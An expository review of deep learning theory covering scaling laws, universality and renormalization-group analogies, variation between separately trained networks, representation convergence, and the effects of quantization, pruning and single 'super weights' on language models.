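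Mathematical guarantees are weaker still. *On the Importance of Contrastive Loss in Multimodal Learning* (2023) says that, in general, a network may need to be exponentially large to follow the infinite-width path. Its proof needs far fewer units because, in the problem it studies, the errors either correct themselves or grow much more slowly than the network learns. Vyas and colleagues warn that their findings apply to a fixed amount of training and might not hold if training time grew with width.

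### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Jamie Simon and colleagues, calls this belief the Discretization Hypothesis. A practical network would be like a weather simulation, which replaces the continuous atmosphere with a grid of points. A finer grid reduces the error but takes more computation. The network's width and depth would correspond to the fineness of the grid, and perhaps the learning rate and the amount of data would too.

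Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They say it means that finite networks typically perform worse than infinite ones but need less data, time, memory and computation. To falsify it, someone would have to show that finite size has a general benefit that can't be obtained any other way.

Vyas and colleagues found one possible counterexample to the hypothesis. When they trained networks repeatedly on the same 50,000 images, half of them with wrong labels, some averages of narrow networks did better on new images than averages of wider ones. This probably doesn't falsify the hypothesis, because the wide networks had fitted the wrong labels, and stopping their training earlier might have given the same benefit. The words "general" and "any other way" also make the hypothesis hard to refute with a single experiment.

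It also needs to specify which infinite network the finite ones approximate. An infinitely wide network trained on a fixed set of examples can fit all of them perfectly, so this limit doesn't describe how loss falls as developers enlarge models and data together. Simon and colleagues think that describing this will probably require a joint limit, in which network size and the amount of data grow in a fixed ratio. The ratio remains a parameter, so the joint limit gives a family of infinite networks, one for each value of the ratio.

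## Are neural scaling laws universal in the physicist's sense?

When developers enlarge a network and its training data together, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve, which they can often extend to predict the loss of models they haven't yet trained. Researchers call the formulas for these curves scaling laws. They are power laws, like those for fluids and magnets near a critical point, and they often still hold when a network's design changes. Several groups have therefore asked whether networks belong to universality classes.

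Let N be the number of weights in a network that predicts text, and D the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in its training data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fit the loss with one formula for a fixed amount of data and another for a fixed size:

loss = E + A/N^a  (fixed D)

loss = E′ + B/D^b  (fixed N)

E and E′ are the losses that remain however large N or D becomes. Some loss always remains because the earlier words in a text don't fully determine the next one. The rest is the reducible loss, which halves with four times as much data if b is 0.5.

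Leaving out the constant distorts the fitted exponent. Suppose the constant is 2 and the reducible loss falls from 1 to 0.5 when the data quadruples. The true exponent is 0.5, but the total loss falls only from 3 to 2.5, so a power law fitted to it has an exponent of about 0.13. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that in practice this mistake can reduce an exponent to less than half its true value.

Developers often combine the two formulas into one:

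loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

This helps them decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more data. But Barkeshli and colleagues found that it often fits measurements much worse than other methods, and they know of no strong theoretical reason for it. In their separate fits, the exponent for network size can change with the amount of data, and the exponent for data can change with network size. The power laws themselves did better, and for data their squared errors were 50 to 100 times smaller than those of the best exponential curves. This rules out exponential curves, but slowly falling curves other than power laws might fit equally well.

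### What the exponents depend on

Water and xenon have different critical temperatures but the same critical exponents. If neural scaling laws are universal in the same sense, E, A and B vary across networks while a and b stay the same.

Some evidence supports universality when only the architecture changes. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced several of the main results about language models using transformers with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens. But the exponent for model size depends partly on which weights are counted. Two well-known studies, from 2020 and 2022, disagreed about how fast networks should grow with the computing budget. Barkeshli and colleagues got either answer, depending on whether they counted the weights of the embedding layer.

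Changing the data has a clearer effect. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on web text, on simpler text generated by small transformers, and on text in which each token depended only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily with the complexity of the text, while the exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5.

Many theories trace the exponents to power laws in the data. *Neural Networks, Scaling Laws and Effective Field Theories*, by Zhang, describes a solvable example, a wide network with fixed random features that trains only its output weights. The strengths of the patterns in its input follow a power law, whose exponent determines how the loss falls. The loss depends on the random weights only through the features they produce, so Zhang can average over the weights and keep an effective theory of the features. In this theory, swapping the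 number of features with the number of training examples leaves the loss unchanged.

Power laws in the data can't be the whole explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers to predict random walks on a graph of 8,192 points joined at random by about 53,000 connections. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law, and correlations along the walks decayed exponentially. The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Counting how often each point follows another would give an exponent of 1 for data, so the exponent depends on the learner as well as the task.

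Many networks therefore follow scaling laws of the same form but with different exponents. In this respect, these laws are more like Weibull's law for brittle solids, whose exponent can differ between batches of glass, than like the Ising class.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

If exponents depend on the data, it may be possible to calculate them from the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, for networks limited by the amount of text rather than by size or computing power. They describe their theory as the first to predict exponents for modern language models trained on natural-language datasets.

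It starts from how far back a network can usefully look. A word affects which words are likely to follow, and this influence weakens with distance. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A network can therefore detect real ones only up to the distance at which n^(−β) equals 1/√P:

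n* = P^(1/2β)

A longer context also makes the next token easier to predict. The theory assumes that the remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^(−γ). If the network makes nearly the best possible use of the tokens within the distance n*, then

reducible loss ∝ (n*)^(−γ) = P^(−γ/2β)

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of γ/(2β) = 0.185 ± 0.013. Training on ten times as much text should let a network use context 3.7 times as long and lower its reducible loss by about 35 per cent. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94 give 0.141 ± 0.025.

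Cagnetta and colleagues then trained networks on increasing amounts of each text. The range of exponents they measured overlapped with the prediction for up to ten of the first twelve points on the TinyStories curve, and for all eight on the WikiText curve. They also separated the loss by n, the number of earlier tokens the network had seen. Predictions from longer contexts needed more data before they improved, but the curves for different n nearly coincided when the team multiplied each loss by n^γ and divided the amount of data by n^(2β). This is a more demanding test than matching a single slope, because the same two exponents must align all the curves.

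The results were similar for networks modelled on GPT-2 and on LLaMA, two families of transformers. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures form a universality class, whose members have the same exponent on a given text but different constants. They expect shallow networks to fall outside this class, because such networks can't learn quickly enough to use the context within n*. Another class might do better than transformers. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, can learn from fewer examples than transformers on artificial data with a hierarchical structure.

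Calculating an exponent from the theory still requires training networks first. Cagnetta and colleagues got β from counts, but there are far too many possible contexts to measure γ that way, so they estimated it from the networks they had trained on the most text. The theory also gives no exponent for network size.

Another weakness is that its rescaling, which makes the curves coincide, multiplies the whole loss by n^γ without first subtracting the constant part that no amount of data can remove. Barkeshli and colleagues did subtract a constant and found an exponent near 0.5 for data, about three times as large. The two groups used different texts and training methods, so the constant may explain only part of this gap. The prediction could still match the measured slope, because the same approximation affects both. But it would then describe the slope only over a limited range of data, whereas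 physicists define a critical exponent by what happens as a system gets arbitrarily close to its critical point.

That range is also small by current standards. In these experiments n* reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while the largest language models train on trillions of tokens and have context windows of more than 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent could change once n* passes that distance.

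### Loss curves that coincide

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared networks throughout training. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights to predict pixels in small images or moves in recorded chess games, and used five random seeds to estimate the average loss at each size. They trained larger networks for longer, following a rule meant to give the lowest loss for the computing power used.

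They then subtracted the estimated irreducible loss from each curve, divided the rest by its value at the end of the run, and measured time as a fraction x of the whole run. The rescaled curves for all sizes fell almost exactly on one another, which physicists call a scaling collapse.

A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a network with p weights has the following loss after training on t tokens:

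loss = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where L₀ is the irreducible loss and a suitable choice of units has absorbed the other constants. The computing cost is proportional to t × p. To find the best division of a fixed budget, we increase t by a small percentage and reduce p by the same percentage. At the optimum, the gain from longer training exactly balances the loss from the smaller network:

μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν)

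With r = ν/μ, this means that t^(−μ) = r p^(−ν) at the end of the run. At a fraction x of the run, the first term is larger by a factor of x^(−μ). The reducible loss, divided by its final value, is therefore

(r x^(−μ) p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) / (r p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) = (r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

The size p has cancelled. If μ and ν are both 0.5, then r = 1, and a quarter of the way through training the reducible loss is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 times its final value. For a network with p = 10,000 in these units, the reducible loss is 0.03 at that point and 0.02 at the end. For one with p = 1,000,000, it is 0.003 and then 0.002.

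The cancellation fails if training time grows at the wrong rate. In this example t should grow in proportion to p. If it grows as p^1.2 instead, the value a quarter of the way through is 1.28 for the smaller network and 1.20 for the larger, so the curves separate. Qiu and colleagues saw the same kind of shift in the chess experiment when they raised the exponent for training time from 1.02 to 1.2. In a simpler type of network, they broke the collapse by using the same learning rate at every width instead of following the µP rules. Among the smaller networks, the curves separated even where the final losses were almost identical, so checking for collapse can reveal a scaling mistake that can't be seen by comparing final losses.

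When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the rescaled loss curves of different model sizes differed by less than the original curves of a single size did between seeds. This held for as much as the last half of the run, because a run with slightly high loss late in training usually also finishes slightly high, so dividing by its final loss cancels much of the random variation. Relative progress is therefore very predictable, but the final loss still varies between seeds.

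The collapse is good evidence for the joint limit that the theory of very wide networks lacks. Vyas and colleagues found that networks of different widths come to behave differently when they train for the same time. Here, training time grew with network size, and the curve kept the same shape. However, the evidence comes from small networks, and the transformers learned from pixels and chess moves instead of ordinary text.

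Physicists find similar collapses when they compare magnets of different sizes near the critical temperature. The shape of the magnet's lattice can change the common curve. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that networks of different sizes share a curve, but that the curve changes with the dataset, architecture and learning-rate schedule. The calculation assumes the power laws, so it doesn't explain them. Qiu and colleagues also proved that a collapse of this kind requires the best achievable loss to follow a power law in computing power. They suggest that a deeper theory might explain both the collapse and the power law, as the renormalization group did for magnets.

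### A renormalization group for learning

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, built such a theory for a simplified network by coarse-graining the patterns in its data. They start from a very wide, lazy network. Its kernel and the data together define a list of patterns, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on from the strongest to the weakest. For many datasets the strength of pattern k falls roughly as

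λ_k = k^(−(1+α))

After training on P examples, the network reproduces the following fraction of pattern k in the desired output:

λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

Here κ is a constant that sets how strongly the training method resists fitting the examples closely. The network learns a pattern almost completely if λ_k is much larger than κ/P, and hardly at all if it is much smaller. The two are equal at

k = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

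which is roughly the number of patterns the network can learn. With α = 1 and κ = 1, it is 100 for 10,000 examples and 1,000 for a million. The table gives the fraction learned in each case.

| Pattern k | Strength λ_k | Fraction learned from 10,000 examples | Fraction learned from 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
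| 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

This also gives a scaling law. If the squared size of pattern k in the desired output falls as k^(−(1+c)), the patterns that the network hasn't learned contribute a loss proportional to P^(−c/(1+α)). When α and c are both 1, a hundred times as much data reduces this part of the loss to a tenth.

In this use of the renormalization group, weak patterns play the role that short distances play in physics. Each step averages over the weakest remaining patterns and removes them, then stretches the numbering of the rest so that the list ends at the same number as before. The procedure stops when only learnable patterns remain.

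In the model so far, the network learns each pattern independently. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add a weak interaction between patterns, of strength U, which can represent the effects of finite width or a change in the loss function. U grows under coarse-graining, so it is relevant. But with more data, more patterns are learnable and the coarse-graining stops sooner, so U grows less. Networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as the data increases, and their loss approaches the power law of a lazy network.

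This is a form of universality, since the exponent no longer depends on U. It still depends on α and c, and therefore on the data and the architecture. The loss can also be slow to approach the common law. Peraza Coppola and colleagues compared an approximate formula for the loss with a fuller calculation. The two agreed from about 1,000 examples without the interaction, but only from about a million with it.

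The flow differs from that of a magnet because the interaction also acts between patterns that aren't neighbours. Its effects grow at a range of rates, and the rules of the flow change as coarse-graining proceeds. As a result, there is no ordinary fixed point like the one that gives the three-dimensional Ising model its exponents. Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested the theory in simulation. They started with a system trained on 1,000 examples and used the flow to choose new settings for one with 500, so that the two would have the same average errors on the patterns they shared, and the simulated errors agreed.

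Their model differs greatly from a language model. It starts from a lazy network and adds only a weak correction, while language models learn new features during their main training. Their model outputs a single number, and its training continues until the weights settle into a steady random motion. The calculation assumes that κ is large enough for training and test errors to be equal, so it can't describe a network that memorises its examples. Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave a quantitative comparison with real networks to future work.

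They also point out a more basic problem, that researchers have no precise and generally accepted notion of scale for data or networks. Peraza Coppola and colleagues rank patterns by strength, while Cagnetta and colleagues use distance along a text. In both theories, more data moves the boundary between what the network can and can't learn, but the boundaries differ and give different formulas for the exponent. Until researchers know which description fits a large language model, they can measure its exponents but can't reliably calculate them.

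### What the average loss leaves open

Even a perfect scaling law for the loss would predict only the average loss over the tokens in a test text. Models with many different sets of abilities can have the same average.

A smooth loss curve can also hide abrupt changes in what a network can do. Barkeshli and colleagues mention theories in which a network learns separate tasks one after another, and the importance of these tasks follows a power law. Suppose the kth task contributes 1/k² to the loss until the network learns it. After the first thousand tasks, the remaining reducible loss is about 1/1,000, and learning the next task lowers it by only 0.1 per cent. The curve looks smooth even though the network has gone from failing at that task to succeeding, and it doesn't show which task the network learned.

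Abilities that need several correct steps can change quickly too. A network that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, completes a ten-step calculation correctly about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. A steady improvement in predicting single tokens can therefore look like a sudden gain in ability.

Rare behaviour hardly affects the average at all. Imagine a situation that accounts for one token in a million. If a network's probability for the correct token there rises from 0.00005 to nearly one, its loss on that token falls by about 10, but its average loss falls by only 0.00001. Two networks could have practically the same loss and behave in opposite ways in that situation. (How far networks with different seeds actually differ in particular skills is a separate question, for experiments to settle.)

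In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues accept a similar limit for their proposed learning mechanics, which aims to predict the average case accurately. Average-case predictions are enough for planning how much data to buy, but a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot will refuse a dangerous request needs a prediction about particular inputs. After a chatbot has learned to predict text, developers also usually train it further, partly to teach it when to refuse, and a scaling law for the loss on ordinary text doesn't cover that stage.

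## Do separately trained networks behave alike?

Two networks with the same average loss can still behave differently on particular inputs. Researchers test for this by training several networks separately and comparing their outputs, internal signals and mistakes. The networks agree closely in some of these comparisons and hardly at all in others.

### The same noise, nearly the same picture

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. If the steps add no further randomness, the starting noise determines which image a given model produces. Two models could both produce convincing images even if one turned a given sample of noise into a horse and the other turned it into a truck.

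In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven diffusion models trained on the same collection of small photographs. The models differed in architecture, training method and how they removed noise. For every two models, the researchers generated 10,000 pairs of pictures, with one picture from each model and both starting from the same noise. They counted the pairs that a copy-detection program rated above 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. Even for the two least similar models, about 70 per cent of the pairs exceeded that score. Two older kinds of image generator, GANs and variational autoencoders, did not show this agreement.

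When the training set is small, mathematics explains the agreement. Suppose that each "photograph" is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and +1. The model receives a noisy number x, where the noise has a typical size σ, and has to estimate the original. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is

tanh(x/σ²)

which rises smoothly from −1 to +1 as x increases. Any network that reaches the lowest possible training loss must compute this function, whatever its weights. As the noise is removed, σ shrinks and the estimate approaches +1 for every positive x, so all such networks turn the same positive noise into +1. A similar formula exists for real photographs, and Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on few photographs come close to it. These models only reproduce their training images.

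As the number of training images grows, the agreement weakens and then returns, by which point the models generate new pictures. The explanation for this later agreement is less certain because nobody has a formula for the distribution of all natural photographs. Zhang and colleagues think the models have all learned the distribution that the training photographs came from. To test this, they trained a second model on pictures generated by a first, and 80 per cent of the pairs then matched.

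The agreement was weaker when the models had to fill in a missing part of a picture. Models with the same type of architecture still agreed, but the two main types, U-Nets and transformers, agreed markedly less with each other. One possible reason is that half-restored pictures are unlike anything the models were trained on. Another is that the filling-in method uses the slope of the network's output as well as the output itself. Zhang and colleagues left both explanations for later work.

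### Which inputs lie close together

Two networks can give the same outputs and still work differently inside. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. To compare two networks, we can check whether both place the same inputs close together. Comparing their lists number by number wouldn't work, because their units may be in a different order.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured the similarity of two networks' representations by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and counting how many were the same. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its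 arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain possible for a network trained on many tasks. It also predicts that larger networks will be better at finding the best representation, and that training will favour simple ones.

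A mathematical argument supports the hypothesis in an idealised world. Some training methods lead a network to give two inputs, a and b, a similarity of about

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If lemons and the colour yellow each occur in 1 per cent of scenes, and together in 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 50 and the similarity is 3.9. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, these frequencies would be the same for pictures and text, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to show in a picture.

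The measured agreement between vision and language models was also modest, reaching only 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours. With ten neighbours per input, the two networks shared 1.6 on average. Chance alone would give about 0.1 shared neighbours for 1,024 inputs, so the agreement is real, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

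### A correction for network size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One popular score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. For n inputs and two networks of width d whose signals are pure, independent noise, it comes out at about

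d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096. The chance overlap between nearest neighbours doesn't depend on width. Depth can raise either kind of score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest result. For two networks with 24 layers each, that is the highest of 576 scores.

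To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures. They then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best-matching layers, and did this for many different shufflings. The score that only 5 per cent of the shufflings exceed becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

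They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbours didn't match across networks. Gröger and colleagues conclude that, as networks improve, their representations become more alike in which inputs are close together, but not in how far apart those inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since complete agreement between representations would imply agreement on neighbours, but not the reverse.

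Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that such comparisons change two things at once, because they compare relations between near neighbours with distances across the whole arrangement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible standards of agreement and finds that the Platonic hypothesis claims agreement by the most demanding standard, while the evidence for it meets a standard near the bottom. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the evidence fits a much weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

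Networks with shared structures can still produce different outputs, so the weaker claim may not be enough to predict behaviour. For example, two networks can place the same sentences close together but draw the line between "true" and "false" in different places. These scores are also averages over ordinary inputs, like the average loss.

### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) showed how much such averages can hide. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

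On new examples of the same kind as the training data, the copies were almost interchangeable. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the examples on average. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. This usually works on the training data, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies scored from 0 to 66 per cent on sentences with the subject and object swapped like this, and from 4 to 76 per cent on sentences with phrases such as "the judge behind the manager".

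*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on these copies, which found that those using the shortcut and those using grammar lie in separate regions of low loss. The seed therefore seems to determine which of the two solutions a copy reaches.

But the copies were fairly consistent in five of the six broad categories of unfamiliar test sentence. In some cases they were consistently wrong. No copy scored above 4 per cent when a passive sentence such as "The senators were helped by the managers" was paired with the false conclusion that the senators helped the managers.

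### What the training data leave open

In 2020, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, drew attention to the general problem. Training is underspecified if it can produce several solutions that do equally well on familiar data but differ elsewhere. A model with two weights shows how this happens. Its output is

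w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on examples in which x₁ and x₂ are equal and the desired output is that same value. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, so two models trained from different random seeds will agree whenever x₁ = x₂. But each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its random initial value. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output is exactly this difference. If it started at 0.8 in one model and −0.5 in the other, the first outputs 0.8 and the second outputs −0.5.

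Adding a training example in which x₁ and x₂ differ makes models trained from different seeds agree, because it fixes both weights. Adding a slight penalty for large weights also makes them agree. Training then moves both weights towards ½, so every model gives an answer close to 0, although no example supports that answer. BERT's errors on passive sentences may arise in this second way, with training leading all the copies to the same shortcut.

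### Repeated pretraining

McCoy and colleagues expected that repeating the pretraining too would produce more variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten complete pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs differed in their initial weights and in the shuffling of the training text.

Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement between models using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common options, where chance agreement is 25 per cent, this means two models choose the same option about 62 per cent of the time. So a developer who retrained one of these models could expect a similar score but different answers to more than a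 third of the questions.

In two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss rose sharply during training, and accuracy ended clearly lower than in the other eight. Statistics of these two runs' weights looked unusual long before their test scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final result reliably.

### Skills that only some seeds acquire

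Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained enough networks to see the whole distribution of outcomes. In one experiment, they taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low.

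This could explain some of the sudden gains in ability that developers report as models grow. Suppose a network scores 90 per cent if it has acquired a skill and 0 if it hasn't. If the chance of acquiring the skill is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent at four successive sizes, the average score rises steadily from 18 to 72 per cent. But a developer who trains one network of each size might see scores of 0, 0, 90 and 90, and conclude that the skill appears at the third size.

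Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, as in "My unicorn does move" and "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules. One moves the main clause's verb, as English does, and the other moves the first suitable verb. The models were then tested on sentences where the rules gave different answers, so following the English rule would score 100 per cent and following the other would score 0. Most three-layer models scored around 70 per cent because they followed neither rule consistently. Of the 80 six-layer models, each trained from a different random seed, most followed the English rule and scored 100 per cent, but some followed the other rule and scored 0.

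Zhao and colleagues also tested larger Qwen2.5 models. Pretraining these many times would have cost too much, so they reset the last layers of a pretrained model to random values and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies of the 500-million-weight model scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10 per cent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all of them answered in the right format. A model three times larger needed fewer exam questions for its copies to agree.

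The split remained when the researchers measured the loss on exam questions instead of the share of correct answers, so pass-or-fail scoring didn't cause it. The distribution of overall training loss across the same seeds had a single smooth peak, so that loss alone would not have revealed that some copies had the skill and others did not.

### Does familiarity predict agreement?

These results suggest that separately trained networks agree where the training data constrain the answer and disagree elsewhere. The Qwen experiment is the best evidence, because the researchers changed the amount of relevant data and agreement changed with it.

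The pattern has exceptions in both directions. BERT's copies agreed on passive sentences although the training data had not taught them the right answer. In the question experiment, some seeds still learned the wrong rule even when all the sentences meant to encourage the English rule did so, perhaps because those sentences were too similar. Training can also fail on familiar inputs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, tested on data like the training data. After removing the variation due to the limited set of test questions, it estimates a typical difference from the average of 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose fine-tuning was unstable.

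More accurately, networks behave alike when the data, or a preference built into the training method, favours one solution strongly enough and training reliably finds it. This is harder to use for prediction. Zhao and colleagues knew that two rules fitted their examples because they had designed the examples that way. For a model trained on trillions of words, nobody can list the rules that fit, so developers may discover that training doesn't settle an answer only when two runs with different random seeds produce different answers.

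A law that holds across seeds on familiar inputs may therefore fail on unfamiliar ones. For example, fine-tuned copies of BERT reliably scored about 84 per cent on sentences like those in the training data, but this regularity didn't predict the 66-point spread in their scores when subjects and objects were swapped. The same doubt applies to the loss curves that coincide for networks of different sizes. On unfamiliar inputs, a law may have to predict the share of seeds that behave in a certain way. Zhao and colleagues found that this share often changes gradually with network size, so such laws may exist, but a developer couldn't use them to determine whether a particular model behaves that way.

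There is much less evidence about behaviour that matters for safety. The closest measurements are of gender bias in *PolyPythias*, such as how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence. These varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the cause was unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. None of these experiments compared how often separately pretrained models refuse dangerous requests or deceive their users.

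### How many seeds?

The largest numbers of seeds come from small networks or from partial retraining, as the table shows.

| Networks | Separate runs | What the researchers repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformers doing addition (Zhao and colleagues) | 200 per size | All of the training |
| BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 100 | Fine-tuning only |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights (Zhao and colleagues) | 80 per data mixture | Last layers reset, then further training |
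| Pythia, 14 to 410 million weights (van der Wal and colleagues) | 10 per size | All of the pretraining |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights (reported by van der Wal and colleagues) | 10 | Pretraining on 210 billion tokens |

For networks with billions of weights, the only evidence from repeated pretraining is one set of ten runs, whose intermediate versions are not public. Ten runs can show that an average score is stable, but they can easily miss a behaviour that only some seeds acquire. If all ten pass a test, the true share of seeds that would fail it could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit would be 95 per cent with one run and 3 per cent with 100.

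## Which small changes alter a network's behaviour as a whole?

Networks trained from different seeds differ in almost every weight, so comparing them doesn't show which differences matter. Researchers can instead make one small change, either to a trained network or to its training, and measure the effect. Physicists would call the change irrelevant, marginal or relevant depending on whether its effect shrinks, persists or grows as the system gets larger.

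The analogy is loose for networks. Nobody has defined a coarse-graining step for a language model, so researchers compare separate models of different sizes, and the larger ones have usually also trained on more text. "Small" is ambiguous too, because changing very few weights can greatly alter the signals inside the network.

### Rounding and removing weights

Developers often save memory through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. With four bits per weight, each weight must take one of 16 values. The unit in the µP example has 10,000 inputs and typical weights of 0.01. If the 16 values run in equal steps from −0.04 to 0.04, rounding shifts a typical weight by about 0.0015, 15 times as far as training moves it. But the learned changes push the unit's signal in the same direction and together add about 1 to it, while the rounding errors have random signs and together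 change it by only about 0.15.

A single very large weight can spoil this. If the group also includes a weight of 1, the 16 values must cover the range from −0.04 to 1, and all the ordinary weights are rounded to just two of them. Developers therefore round small groups of weights separately or store the largest weights exactly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that simple rounding worked with much larger groups if they kept one particular weight exact and reduced the size of the other outliers.

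Networks also tolerate pruning, the removal of many of their weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 result that developers can remove 30 to 50 per cent of a pretrained transformer's weights without retraining it. Performance collapses once the share removed passes a sharp threshold.

Removing whole layers does more damage. *PIP* (2025) gives results for OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. The table shows the models' perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones.

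| Weights in the full model | No layers removed | 12.5% removed | About 21% removed | About 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

Removing about a fifth of the layers multiplies perplexity by 2.3 in the smallest model and by 1.5 in the largest. Removing a fixed share therefore has less effect in larger models, as expected of an irrelevant change, though all three models are small by current standards. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) found a similar pattern after pruning models and retraining them to represent texts as lists of numbers. Removing up to 30 or 40 per cent of the layers raised the final loss only slightly, and the loss depended more on how many weights remained than on the share of layers kept.

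Averages can hide larger changes in particular skills. When Yu and colleagues removed 7,000 of the largest weights from Llama-7B, another model from Meta, its average accuracy on seven tests fell by 0.9 percentage points, but its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell by 3.6 points. Neither figure measures whether a pruned chatbot would still refuse the same requests.

### One weight among billions

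Those 7,000 weights did not include the one that Yu and colleagues call the super weight. Setting that weight alone to zero left Llama-7B unable to write meaningful text. Its average accuracy fell from 70 to 35 per cent, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211.

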